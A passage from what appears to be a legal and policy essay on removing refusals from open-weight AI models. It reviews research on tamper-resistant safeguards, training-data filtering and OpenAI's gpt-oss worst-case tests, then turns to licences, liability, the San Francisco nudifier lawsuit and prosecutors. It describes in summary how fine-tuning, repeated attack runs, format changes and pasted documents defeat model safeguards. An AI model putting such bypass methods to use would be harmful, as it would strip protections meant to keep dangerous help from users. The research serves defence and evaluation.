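Ordinary refusals usually give way after a small amount of retraining. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to change this with a method called TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. They started with a version of Meta's Llama 3 that has 8 billion weights and trained it to do badly on questions about weapons-related science. Then they repeatedly simulated an attacker retraining the model to recover that knowledge, and adjusted the weights so that the simulated attack would fail. In simplified form, the method looks for the weights θ that minimise

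λ₁ × average[L₁(attack(θ))] + λ₂ × L₂(θ)

where attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack. L₁ is low if the attacked model remains unsure what to write about the restricted subject, and L₂ is low if the model keeps its other abilities. The two λs set the balance between these aims. For biology, the first aim counted four times as much as the second.

Tamirisa and colleagues measured the results with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge related to weapons, on which guessing scores 25%. The unprotected model got 70.5% of the biology questions right. After up to 26 different attacks, models with other defences averaged between 61% and 66%, while the TAR model averaged 35.2%. TAR worked even better in chemistry and cybersecurity, where the model's scores stayed close to 25%. The protection also lowered the model's scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage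 points.

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After retraining, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR version and 72.5% against the ordinary model.

The results on weapons knowledge did not hold up well either. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined TAR and a similar defence, RepNoise. They repeated three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, with random variation between runs. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third brought the biology score to about 45%. In the reruns, the best attempt with each attack scored above 60%, close to the unprotected model. The best result matters more than the average because an attacker can keep trying and use whichever attempt works.

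Small changes to the training software made the attacks more reliable. An early TAR model scored no better than guessing in the standard test format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in an ordinary chat format. The model had therefore kept more of the knowledge than the standard test suggested.

TAR also had side effects that did not show up in the original tests. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to below 5%, and the later TAR model often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" TAR also weakened refusals of harmful requests outside the danger it targeted. On one test of general harmful requests, the early TAR model complied 58.3% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the model without the defence.

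Qi and colleagues compare assessing a model's tamper resistance to rating a safe. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks. The researchers recommend that developers of tamper-resistant models limit their claims in a similar way.

### The test of 21 models

The broadest recent test is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), by a team led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security. The team tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models and searched through 40 settings for each combination. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge, because an incompetent model is of little use to a criminal even if it agrees to everything.

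Another AI model scored the answers from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. All 21 models, including five versions of Llama 3 with special defences, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The TAR version reduced the worst score by 0.12, but before any attack it got only about 18% of the general-knowledge questions right, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version.

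The team then applied seven defences to three models, and no defence withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some helped against a weaker attack, in which training was short and only 2% of the examples were harmful. With its settings tuned, one defence, Booster, cut the score of one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. The team also found that even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals, so such a defence could be valuable to a business that wants to customise a model without doing this by accident, but it would not stop someone who set out to remove the refusals.

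Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, although tampering also succeeded against models with 32 and 70 billion in more limited tests. The nine methods did not include abliteration, so the results do not directly measure resistance to Heretic. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, describes another gap in such tests. People who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal calculations without changing any weights, which costs much less than retraining. A model could therefore resist retraining and still be easy to misuse.

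In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Saad Hossain, who led the study, says that current defences do not seem strong enough to guarantee that a released model stays safe no matter who modifies it. His colleague Sirisha Rambhatla still considers open-weight models essential to research and accountability.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals cannot make it output something it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some on all of the text and others on versions without material related to biological threats.

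The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which amounted to about 8% of the documents in the main training set. A small AI model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, could then review the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped this review and removed every flagged document. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

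The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. On the harder of two biology tests, they scored no better than chance. They also withstood up to 10,000 weight updates of retraining on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times what earlier defences could take. Retraining on harmless text did not bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid a leading defence that developers add after the main training.

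O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps large in absolute terms. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and someone who can run a hundred steps can easily run thousands. They expect finding the right text to be the main obstacle. They used an existing collection of 24,453 documents, part of a set of data and tests that cost over $200,000 to make. Compiling truly dangerous material might be harder still, because the attacker would need to know what to look for.

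Researchers have since tried to make relearning slower. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual words or parts of words from the training data instead of whole documents. In models with 1.8 billion weights, an attacker needed 13 times as much text to restore the missing knowledge as when a leading method had been used to make a trained model forget it. Filtering out whole documents raised the amount of text needed to only 1.5 times that of the forgetting method, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found with other models and defences.

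Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by training a model to do badly on one subject while it learned everything else. Bringing a model with 1 billion weights up to the level of an unfiltered one then took more than 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. They suppressed medicine, which is a convenient test subject but also shows how a broad filter could produce a model that few hospitals would want.

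Filtering is also difficult at full scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality. Filtering requires deciding which of hundreds of millions of documents are dangerous, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls getting enough accurate labels a critical challenge. The paper proposes steering dangerous knowledge into one part of the model during training, so that the developer can delete that part before release. This is meant to work even if some labels are wrong.

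Developers cannot yet prove that a filtered model will not regain the information that was filtered out. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that measuring how much information a model holds at release cannot guarantee that it will relearn slowly. They constructed a model that held none of the information but recovered it in a single step. The example is artificial, so it does not show that real filtered models fail this way, but it rules out a safety certificate based only on that measurement. Rosati also led the work on RepNoise, one of the two defences that Qi and colleagues broke.

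### What filtering cannot prevent

A user can supply the knowledge that filtering removed. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions with the help of another AI model, and their filtered models answered them well when given the summary of a relevant scientific paper with each question. Someone could do the same by pasting in a document or connecting the model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the document could read it themselves, so the model may add little. It could still help by explaining a paper that the person does not understand.

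Circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of a harmful subject, made the models worse at using such documents. It worked well in combination with filtering, but no combination stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the documents.

Filtering has a more basic limit, which is that many crimes require no rare knowledge. A model needs only ordinary language to write a scam letter or a story about child abuse. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish precise facts, which come from a small share of the training documents, from general tendencies such as being rude or agreeing to harmful requests. They tested another team's models, trained on text filtered for toxic content, and found that these did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. Filtering may do more for image generators, since a generator that has seen no nudity should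 be worse at making fake nudes.

Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, raised another objection with the Financial Times, that a model that lacks information about a danger may fail to detect that someone is using it for harm. Two research teams found some evidence for this, as models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this applies to tendencies and not to scientific facts. The objection is most serious for a model that still has to detect harmful requests in order to refuse them. It matters much less once someone has removed the refusals, because a model that identifies a weapons project and helps anyway is more dangerous than one that lacks the information to help.

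*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering training data one of the strongest defences available for open-weight models, but recommends combining it with other defences. Researchers do not yet know which training material produces which abilities. This is a particular problem for hacking, since the code that teaches a model to repair software probably also helps it attack software.

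### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer can also accept that people will remove the refusals and ask how much damage the model could then do. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They first retrained the larger gpt-oss model until it refused almost no unsafe requests, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology and hacking, using OpenAI's own methods.

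The biology training raised gpt-oss's scores considerably, partly because the model no longer refused. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and about as well on tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. Other open-weight models already came close to gpt-oss on most measures. The hacking training hardly helped. The original model had never refused in the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and its main weaknesses were general, such as giving up too early. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a small risk.

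OpenAI had also filtered its data mildly, cutting several biology-related datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this filtering, and found no clear difference in biology. This result does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving some datasets is a much weaker measure than removing every flagged document. It does show that a developer can truthfully say it filtered its data even when the filtering had very little effect.

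The reassuring result applies to one model in the summer of 2025. OpenAI was already treating its newest closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as highly capable in biology and chemistry then. According to WYSU, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, so some may well have reached that level by the summer of 2026. Wallace and colleagues warn against looking only at the risk each release adds, because small increases can add up to a dangerous level.

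Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI in testing open-weight models against malicious retraining before release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model its authors know of whose developer reported such testing.

### Technology and law side by side

The table compares the two technical approaches with criminal law, takedowns and civil claims. Takedowns and civil claims mostly depend on a rightholder or a victim to act.

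| | Tamper-resistant refusals | Filtered training data | Takedowns and civil claims | Criminal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it stops | People who weaken refusals by accident, and perhaps some casual modifiers | People who depend on the model for rare technical knowledge | Hosts that cooperate, and modifiers with a name and something to lose | People whose criminal purpose or illegal output a prosecutor can prove |
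| When it acts | As soon as someone tries to change the model | Whenever someone asks about the missing subject | After someone publishes a model or causes harm | Usually after a crime, sometimes during preparation |
| What evasion costs | Often little more than repeated attempts | Specialist text and retraining, or just a document to paste in | A new account or another host | Staying hidden, with prison as the risk |
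| Does it work across borders? | Yes | Yes | Only if a host complies or a foreign court helps | Only if police and courts in the other country cooperate |
| Does it work against anonymous people? | Yes | Yes | A takedown does, but a claim for damages needs a defendant | Only once police identify them |
| What it costs legitimate users | Weaker general abilities in several tests | Gaps in knowledge, felt most by doctors and scientists | Loss of lawful modified models | Little if the offence is narrow, much more if it covers all refusal removal |

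Technical safeguards have a clear advantage over the law against anonymous people and people abroad, because the safeguards go wherever the model file goes. The law is more useful when a model needs no special knowledge to do harm. For example, a model used for fraud may have ordinary training data, but the person who sold it for that purpose can still go to prison.

Filtering training data also affects everyone who uses the model, including vaccine researchers who would never misuse it, while a narrow criminal offence affects only those who commit it. Filtering is therefore better suited to the few subjects where a single misuse could kill many people. It is a poor way to deal with common offences, because the developer would have to remove a great deal of useful knowledge to prevent very little crime.

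### Would a stronger safeguard count as a lock?

Better safeguards would also strengthen legal claims under section 1201. Refusals that withstood both clever prompts and harmless retraining would resolve the Register of Copyrights' doubts about treating safety training as an access control.

Tamper resistance would not answer the stronger objection, because anyone could still open the file and copy the weights. It would therefore help a developer in court mainly if it came with encryption or another real barrier to accessing the weights.

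Filtering training data gives a developer even weaker legal claims. If the knowledge was never in the model, someone who adds it has not bypassed a technical protection. A licence claim would be uncertain too. Meta's use policy for Llama bans intentionally circumventing "safety measures", but a hospital that trained a filtered model on virology could argue that missing knowledge is not a safety measure, or that it never meant to circumvent one. A developer that wanted to rely on the ban would need to tell users what it had left out and why.

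### How better safeguards could raise the standard of care

Tamirisa and colleagues warned in 2024 that developers might fail to take reasonable care if people could easily adapt their models to cause critical harm. A lawsuit on that basis is hard to win while no method reliably prevents tampering, because a court is unlikely to call a company careless for leaving out a precaution that would not have worked. A developer accused of releasing a model with removable refusals can cite Hossain and colleagues, who found that every defence they tried failed.

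Filtering weakens that defence in biology. Under Learned Hand's formula, the burden of this precaution looks small, because the filter in O'Brien's experiment cost very little. The developer would answer that the burden also includes what doctors and biologists lose through filtering, and that the results come from models much smaller and less capable than the ones companies now release. A claimant could still point to a specific precaution with published figures, which no one can do for refusals.

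The same argument would be of little help to Ruth, the passer-by injured by a home-made bomb. Instructions for simple explosives are available elsewhere, and her attacker could have pasted them into a filtered model. Filtering is most likely to matter in a case involving a rare pathogen, where the attacker had no other practical source of help.

Testing may become part of reasonable care sooner than any particular safeguard. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should include the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. A claimant could cite this against a competitor that tested only the version with its refusals intact. The competitor might reply that hardly anyone else runs such tests, but a similar argument about radios would not have protected the tugboat owner in the 1932 case. A small developer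 could fairly object to the cost of testing on OpenAI's scale, but removing the refusals and repeating the usual tests is far cheaper.

Developers also take a legal risk if they promise too much. Under the EU's new product liability directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than the public can expect, and advertising a model as tamper-proof raises that expectation. A limited claim would be easier to defend. Like the rating on a safe, it could state which attacks the developer tried, how much retraining the model withstood and which abilities came back.

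### Fewer modifiers, and easier to find

Noam Schwartz of Alice told NPR that removing refusals currently takes no more than a laptop costing about $400. If it took a specialist collection of documents and days of work by someone who understood the subject, most hobbyists would probably give up. The people left would include companies and well-organised criminals. Companies can be traced through their addresses and bank accounts, and even criminals might leave traces when they rented computing power or hired experts.

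The extra work would also be evidence of the person's purpose. Someone who runs Heretic can say they only wanted a model that doesn't lecture them. That explanation is much less believable from someone who spent months collecting papers on making a virus more contagious and trained a model on them. A prosecutor would still have to rule out legitimate research, but the choice of documents would be far stronger evidence than a general removal of refusals.

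These gains depend on what happens after someone first defeats the safeguards. If one skilled modifier restores a model's missing knowledge and posts the result, anyone can download it for free. But a host would then have one dangerous file to look for instead of thousands of interchangeable ones, so removing it quickly might be worthwhile. Modifiers could also switch to a model with weaker safeguards, so a careful developer may protect its own reputation without making dangerous help much harder to find.

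The extra effort of modifying a tamper-resistant model would not bring modifiers under the EU's rules for model providers either. The heaviest retraining in O'Brien's tests used about 305 million tokens, compared with 550 billion in the original training, so it took about 0.06% of the original computing power. The European Commission's threshold is one-third, about 600 times as much.

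## Who could realistically bring a claim

Nobody appears to have sued a person simply for removing the refusals from an open-weight model. A claimant needs a reason to sue, the legal right to do so and enough evidence. They must also find the defendant, show that a court has jurisdiction over that person, and win something worth the expense. Developers, victims and public authorities tend to have trouble meeting different requirements.

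### Why developers prefer letters to lawsuits

A developer whose licence bans refusal removal, such as Meta, has the right to sue someone who accepted that licence and then posted a modified model, but it has no good reason to do so. A case against a hobbyist would bring in little money and would not take the model out of circulation. It could also produce a ruling that harms the developer far more than the modifier did.

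Part of the risk comes from how developers get their training data. They scrape text from other people's websites, sometimes in breach of the sites' terms, and many are defending lawsuits over it. Henderson and Lemley explain that a company that relies on scraping is probably better off if courts hold that federal copyright law overrides such terms, because the website owner then has no contract claim to fall back on if the company's fair-use defence succeeds. The company would undermine that position by arguing in another court that its own terms are binding. Henderson and Lemley suggest that this may be why Google had not sought remedies against the companies scraping YouTube.

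Meta has a further difficulty because it has repeatedly tried to keep scrapers off its social networks and wants courts to enforce Facebook's terms. Henderson and Lemley think AI developers make unsympathetic claimants, and a judge who disliked Meta's case over a free model might write an opinion that weakened Facebook's terms too.

To get more than a contract remedy, Meta would have to argue that it owns copyright in the weights, and it could lose. If it lost, competitors could rely on the ruling too. For example, a very large company that got Llama from someone else could ignore the rule that companies of its size must ask Meta for permission.

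No court has ruled on Meta's claim of ownership, so Meta can keep making it. A letter like the one Heretic received may get some models removed without a court ruling. Henderson and Lemley have seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms, and note that business users may obey, to avoid the cost of litigation, even terms they could defeat in court.

They also expect developers to enforce bans on competition long before bans on misuse. That seems right, because a rival that trains on a developer's model may take the developer's customers, while a hobbyist with an uncensored copy does not. The most likely exception would be a company selling access to a modified Llama, because it makes money from the model and has assets.

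### Why many Chinese developers have no claim

Alibaba released Qwen3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence. Both licences let anyone modify the models, so neither company has a claim against someone who removes its model's refusals, even if a court decides that copyright protects model weights. No American company or regulator can bring that claim on their behalf.

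Apache 2.0 also describes its copyright permission as irrevocable. Alibaba could put stricter terms on its next model, but people could go on modifying the old one.

Alibaba could still object to a missing licence notice or a misleading use of its name, but the modifier could fix either problem by editing the download page.

### Injured people

Victims have the strongest motive to sue and can usually show that they suffered a legal wrong, but they struggle to show who had a part in it besides the person who hurt them.

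David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, said in an interview that it is almost impossible for women and girls shown in fake nude images to work out which website made a picture (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). Victims of text models may be worse off, because the target of a scam letter may never learn that an AI model wrote it, let alone which version. Unless police seize the criminal's computer, the victim has no evidence against whoever modified the model.

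The end user is easier to sue if the victim knows them, and the award can be large. In a case that did not involve AI, a New York court awarded more than $4.2 million to a victim whose former friend had spread her intimate images, according to Veridian Legal's *Victim of Former Friend’s Hateful Harassment Campaign Awarded $4.2 Million* (2026). The defendant had defaulted, however, and a victim who wins a judgment of that size may not be able to collect all of it.

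Lawyers who work for a share of the damages need a defendant who can pay, which helps explain why so much private litigation concerns Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX. O'Brien (2026), in *Two firms take on AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, reported that two prominent law firms had asked to lead a class action. According to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*, a federal judge in California let women suing over fake sexual images use pseudonyms because their fear of retaliation was reasonable. The ruling removes one deterrent for victims but doesn't help them identify an anonymous defendant.

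### People v. Sol Ecom

The most informative case so far is San Francisco's August 2024 lawsuit against the operators of 16 websites that "undress" women and girls in photographs. City Attorney David Chiu's office got the idea when two of his senior litigators, both mothers of teenage daughters, read an article about girls victimised by such images. Chiu told Mantzarlis he was surprised that nobody had gone after the sites before. At the launch, he said he wanted to close the sites and alert the public to this form of abuse, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024).

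The San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025) traces websites that sell fake nude images to open-source image generators. Anyone can train such a model on more pictures, and people did this to make versions that were very good at pornography. Some of those versions could replace a clothed body in a photograph with a realistic nude one and keep the face. The original developers added safeguards to later releases, but the earlier releases and the pornographic versions stayed in circulation. Websites then built simple pages for using these models and charged for the pictures.

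This is closely related to refusal removal, though most of the work went into teaching the models a new skill. The city sued all the named defendants as alleged owners and operators of websites, and did not sue anyone for modifying the models.

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent business act or practice". Because this covers "unlawful" acts, a public lawyer can bring a civil case when a business breaks almost any other law. The city alleged that each operator had broken state and federal laws against distributing intimate images without consent, or had helped its customers break them. Six of the ten named defendants face a second claim under child-abuse and obscenity laws, because their sites also accepted pictures of children.

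A private person can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property, and most victims of fake images have lost neither. The city attorney can sue without showing such a loss. He also doesn't have to trace a picture to a site, because he can prove what the site does by showing how it works and how it advertises. For example, one site told visitors they didn't need to waste time taking a woman out on dates when they could "just use" the service to get her nudes.

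**Finding the defendants.** The San Francisco City Attorney's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2024) named five companies and one man, plus 50 unnamed defendants as placeholders. By March 2025 the city had named five companies and five individuals across the United States, Britain, Estonia, Spain and China, and linked them to 22 sites.

The sites depended on better-known businesses. Customers signed in with Google, Apple or Discord accounts, and many could pay through PayPal or by card. The city therefore asked the court to require web hosts, domain registrars, payment processors and sign-in providers to stop helping the sites once they had notice of an injunction. A San Francisco court can enforce such an order more easily against a company like PayPal than against an operator in Estonia.

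In May 2025 the court approved a settlement with Briver, a New Mexico company that had run two of the sites. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025), Briver agreed to pay $100,000 and never to operate such a site again. By then, ten sites were offline or unavailable in California, and some registrars had helped without waiting for a judgment.

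Chiu told Mantzarlis that by February 2026 the city had served eight defendants with the lawsuit and settled with two, Briver and a man in Illinois. It expected to win by default against at least three more, all companies registered in Britain or Estonia, and was still trying to serve a defendant in China. The number of closed sites had risen only to 11, "at least in California".

Those are respectable results against defendants on three continents, but the closures may not last. The complaint describes two operators who moved their undressing feature to a new site in 2024 and assured customers that the functions and prices would not change. The modified models are still available to anyone who wants to start another site. Legal experts also warned that the litigation could provoke wider free-speech challenges, according to the Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction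 in deepfake pornography case* (2025).

A city attorney would find it harder to bring a case like this against Abliteration.ai, because an undressing site breaks the law through its ordinary business, while most of what an uncensored chat model writes is legal. The city would have to find customers for whom the service had produced something illegal, or persuade a judge that selling the model was "unfair" because its harms clearly outweighed its benefits. To rebut the unfairness claim, security testers would testify about the model's benefits.

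### Other suits have targeted services too

In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline HK, the Hong Kong company behind an undressing app called CrushAI. The suit, filed in Hong Kong, sought to stop the company from advertising on Meta's platforms (404 Media, *Meta sues nudify app that keeps advertising on Instagram*) and did not concern a modified model. Meta alleged that the company had run more than 87,000 ads that broke Meta's rules (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Meta sues Joy Timeline HK over alleged abuse of ad rules*).

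This case was much easier for Meta than one over Llama would be. Meta could name a company to sue, had its own records of the ads, and wanted to end the bad publicity. It did not have to prove that it owned any weights. Even so, suing one company may not have been enough, since Bellingcat's *Meta’s Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025) linked other companies to CrushAI.

A New Jersey teenager has sued the company behind ClothOff, another undressing service, over a fake nude image of her, Fox News reports in *Teen girl sues AI company ClothOff over fake nude images*. It is unclear which company that is. San Francisco's complaint alleges that Sol Ecom, a Florida corporation, owns the ClothOff site, but Italy's data regulator addressed an October 2025 order about ClothOff to a company in the British Virgin Islands.

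On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies over Grok under their consumer-protection laws. Virginia's complaint comes closest to treating the removal of safeguards as the wrong itself. It alleges that the companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to attract users and that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*). SpaceX's AI subsidiary replied that it had promptly tightened its protections when people misused the tool.

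If Virginia wins, a state could make a similar argument against a company that removes the safety training from a downloaded model and sells access to it. The comparison is limited because Grok's makers were responsible for every stage of their own product, and the state can point to the large number of images that users made with it. A company selling uncensored text may leave no such public evidence, and it has told its customers plainly that the safeguards are gone.

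Public lawyers have also pressed the app stores and payment platforms that these services use. In July 2026 Chiu wrote to Apple and Google demanding that they remove 13 undressing apps and accusing them of "aiding and abetting" the spread of the images. Google said it had already deleted hundreds of such apps, including five that Chiu had reported, and Apple removed three and contacted the makers of four others, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action against* (2026). A group of state attorneys general has asked payment platforms to drop sellers connected with such tools, according to the Alaska Department of Law. These requests cost far less than a trial, but they would achieve little against a free model on Hugging Face, which has no payments to cut off.

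None of these actions targets a person for publishing edited weights or writing a removal tool.

### Regulators

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer regulator, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It could easily act against a paid service that lied about storing customers' requests. A service that honestly advertises an uncensored model is not deceiving anyone, so the FTC would have to show that it was unfair, meaning that it caused substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by the service's benefits.

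In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission brought a similar case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, accusing it of giving customers the means to produce fake reviews. The agency set the resulting order aside in December 2025, so it now seems unlikely to pursue a text service merely because customers could misuse it.

European data regulators have a firmer basis for acting against image services, because a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data and an undressing site processes it without that person's consent. Italy's regulator ordered ClothOff's operator to stop processing Italian users' data. Regulators have almost no basis for acting against someone who edits a chat model at home, because EU data law exempts purely personal activities and the edit usually involves no personal data.

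National market-surveillance authorities check whether products sold in the EU follow its rules, and the AI Act extends their work to AI systems. They could use the Act's new ban on systems that make sexual images without consent. Fines for prohibited systems can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. If a seller outside Europe ignores the authorities, they can in serious cases have online intermediaries restrict access to that seller.

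They can enforce much less against an uncensored text service, and nothing against a hobbyist who supplies a model non-commercially. The European Commission, which directly supervises general-purpose models, could pursue only the original developer, because removing a model's refusals does not make someone a provider.

### Prosecutors

A prosecutor does not need a defendant with money and can get warrants for a suspect's computer and payment records, which solves two of the problems that stop private claimants. But the prosecutor still has to prove intent, and that proof is usually missing when a person posts a general-purpose model.

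Prosecutors also have to choose among cases. Tracing an anonymous modifier abroad could take months and require help from another country's police, and the suspect could then say that the model was for fiction. Someone who used the model for fraud or abuse images has left victims and evidence. Prosecutors would probably charge that person rather than the supplier, as they did in the Wisconsin case over Stable Diffusion images, unless the supplier had sold the model to criminals. Private companies can sometimes do the tracing for them, as Microsoft did with Storm-2139, but Microsoft had server logs.

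### Claimants and targets compared

The table assumes that the developer's licence bans removing the model's refusals. If the developer used Apache 2.0 or MIT instead, it has no licence or copyright claim over the removal.

| Claimant | Anonymous modifier | Named toolmaker | Commercial service | Host | End user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Weak: hard to identify, with little to recover | Weak: may never have accepted the licence | Plausible: earns money from the model and can pay | Weak: has substantial lawful uses | Weak: developer can seldom prove a loss |
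| Injured person | Weak: nobody to serve with a claim | Weak: too far from the injury | Plausible: produced the harmful answer | Weak: section 230 blocks most US claims | Plausible: did the harm |
| State attorney general or city attorney | Weak: usually not a business | Weak: tool has lawful uses | Plausible: *Sol Ecom* is a precedent for illegal images | Weak: section 230 again | Weak: consumer law mainly covers businesses |
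| Consumer or data regulator | Weak: usually sells nothing | Unavailable: a free tool handles no customer data | Plausible: has customers and their data | Weak: US takedown duty covers images, not models | Weak: private use is largely exempt |
| Prosecutor | Weak: little proof of intent | Weak: misuse by strangers is not enough | Plausible: if it knew of a customer's crime | Weak: general knowledge is not enough | Plausible: committed the crime |
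| EU market-surveillance authority | Unavailable: supply is not commercial | Unavailable: a free tool is not a system on the market | Plausible: for banned image systems | Weak: can restrict access, but did not supply the system | Unavailable: private use is outside the rules |

The commercial service is the one target that every claimant could plausibly sue, largely because it has a name, customers and income. "Plausibly" here means only that a sensible lawyer might file the case. The named toolmaker is also easy to find, but that helps very little when the tool is free and legal.

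### What two cases might be worth

Suppose that Meta sues a hobbyist who removed Llama's refusals at home and shared the result with nobody. Suppose also that San Francisco sues a paid image service that made illegal pictures for 1,000 customers. A claimant who cared only about money would compare the cost of suing with

expected recovery = chance of winning × award × share it can collect

The awards below come from statutes. US copyright law allows $750 to $30,000 per work in ordinary cases, and San Francisco is seeking $2,500 per violation in its complaint. The chances and shares are guesses, chosen to be generous to Meta.

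| | Private removal | Paid service |
|---|---|---|
| Award | $30,000 for one work | 1,000 × $2,500 = $2.5 million |
| Chance of winning | 20% | 50% |
| Share collected | One third | 5% |
| Expected recovery | $2,000 | $62,500 |

Meta's $2,000 would pay for a few hours of a lawyer's time, while a copyright case that goes to trial can easily cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Even the $150,000 maximum for wilful infringement would raise the figure only to $10,000. Meta might also have to pay the hobbyist's legal fees if it lost. The Copyright Office runs a cheaper small-claims tribunal, but the hobbyist could refuse to take part. Meta would also first have to discover an edit that someone made on a private computer.

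The city's figure looks better because its penalties grow with the number of violations, while copyright damages are limited per work, however many people use it. If Meta sued a service built on one Llama model, it might do better to claim the service's profits. A service with 1,000 customers paying $20 a month takes in $240,000 a year, before expenses.

Briver settled for $100,000, the penalty for just 40 violations, which shows how far a real recovery can fall below the theoretical maximum. The complaint lists seven city lawyers, so the money may not have covered their time. But the city also wanted to close the sites, and the hobbyist and the service differ most in what a court order would achieve. It would cut off the service's 1,000 customers at once, but would delete only the hobbyist's copy of a model that thousands of people have. Some of the service's customers would then look for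 another site or learn to run a modified model themselves.
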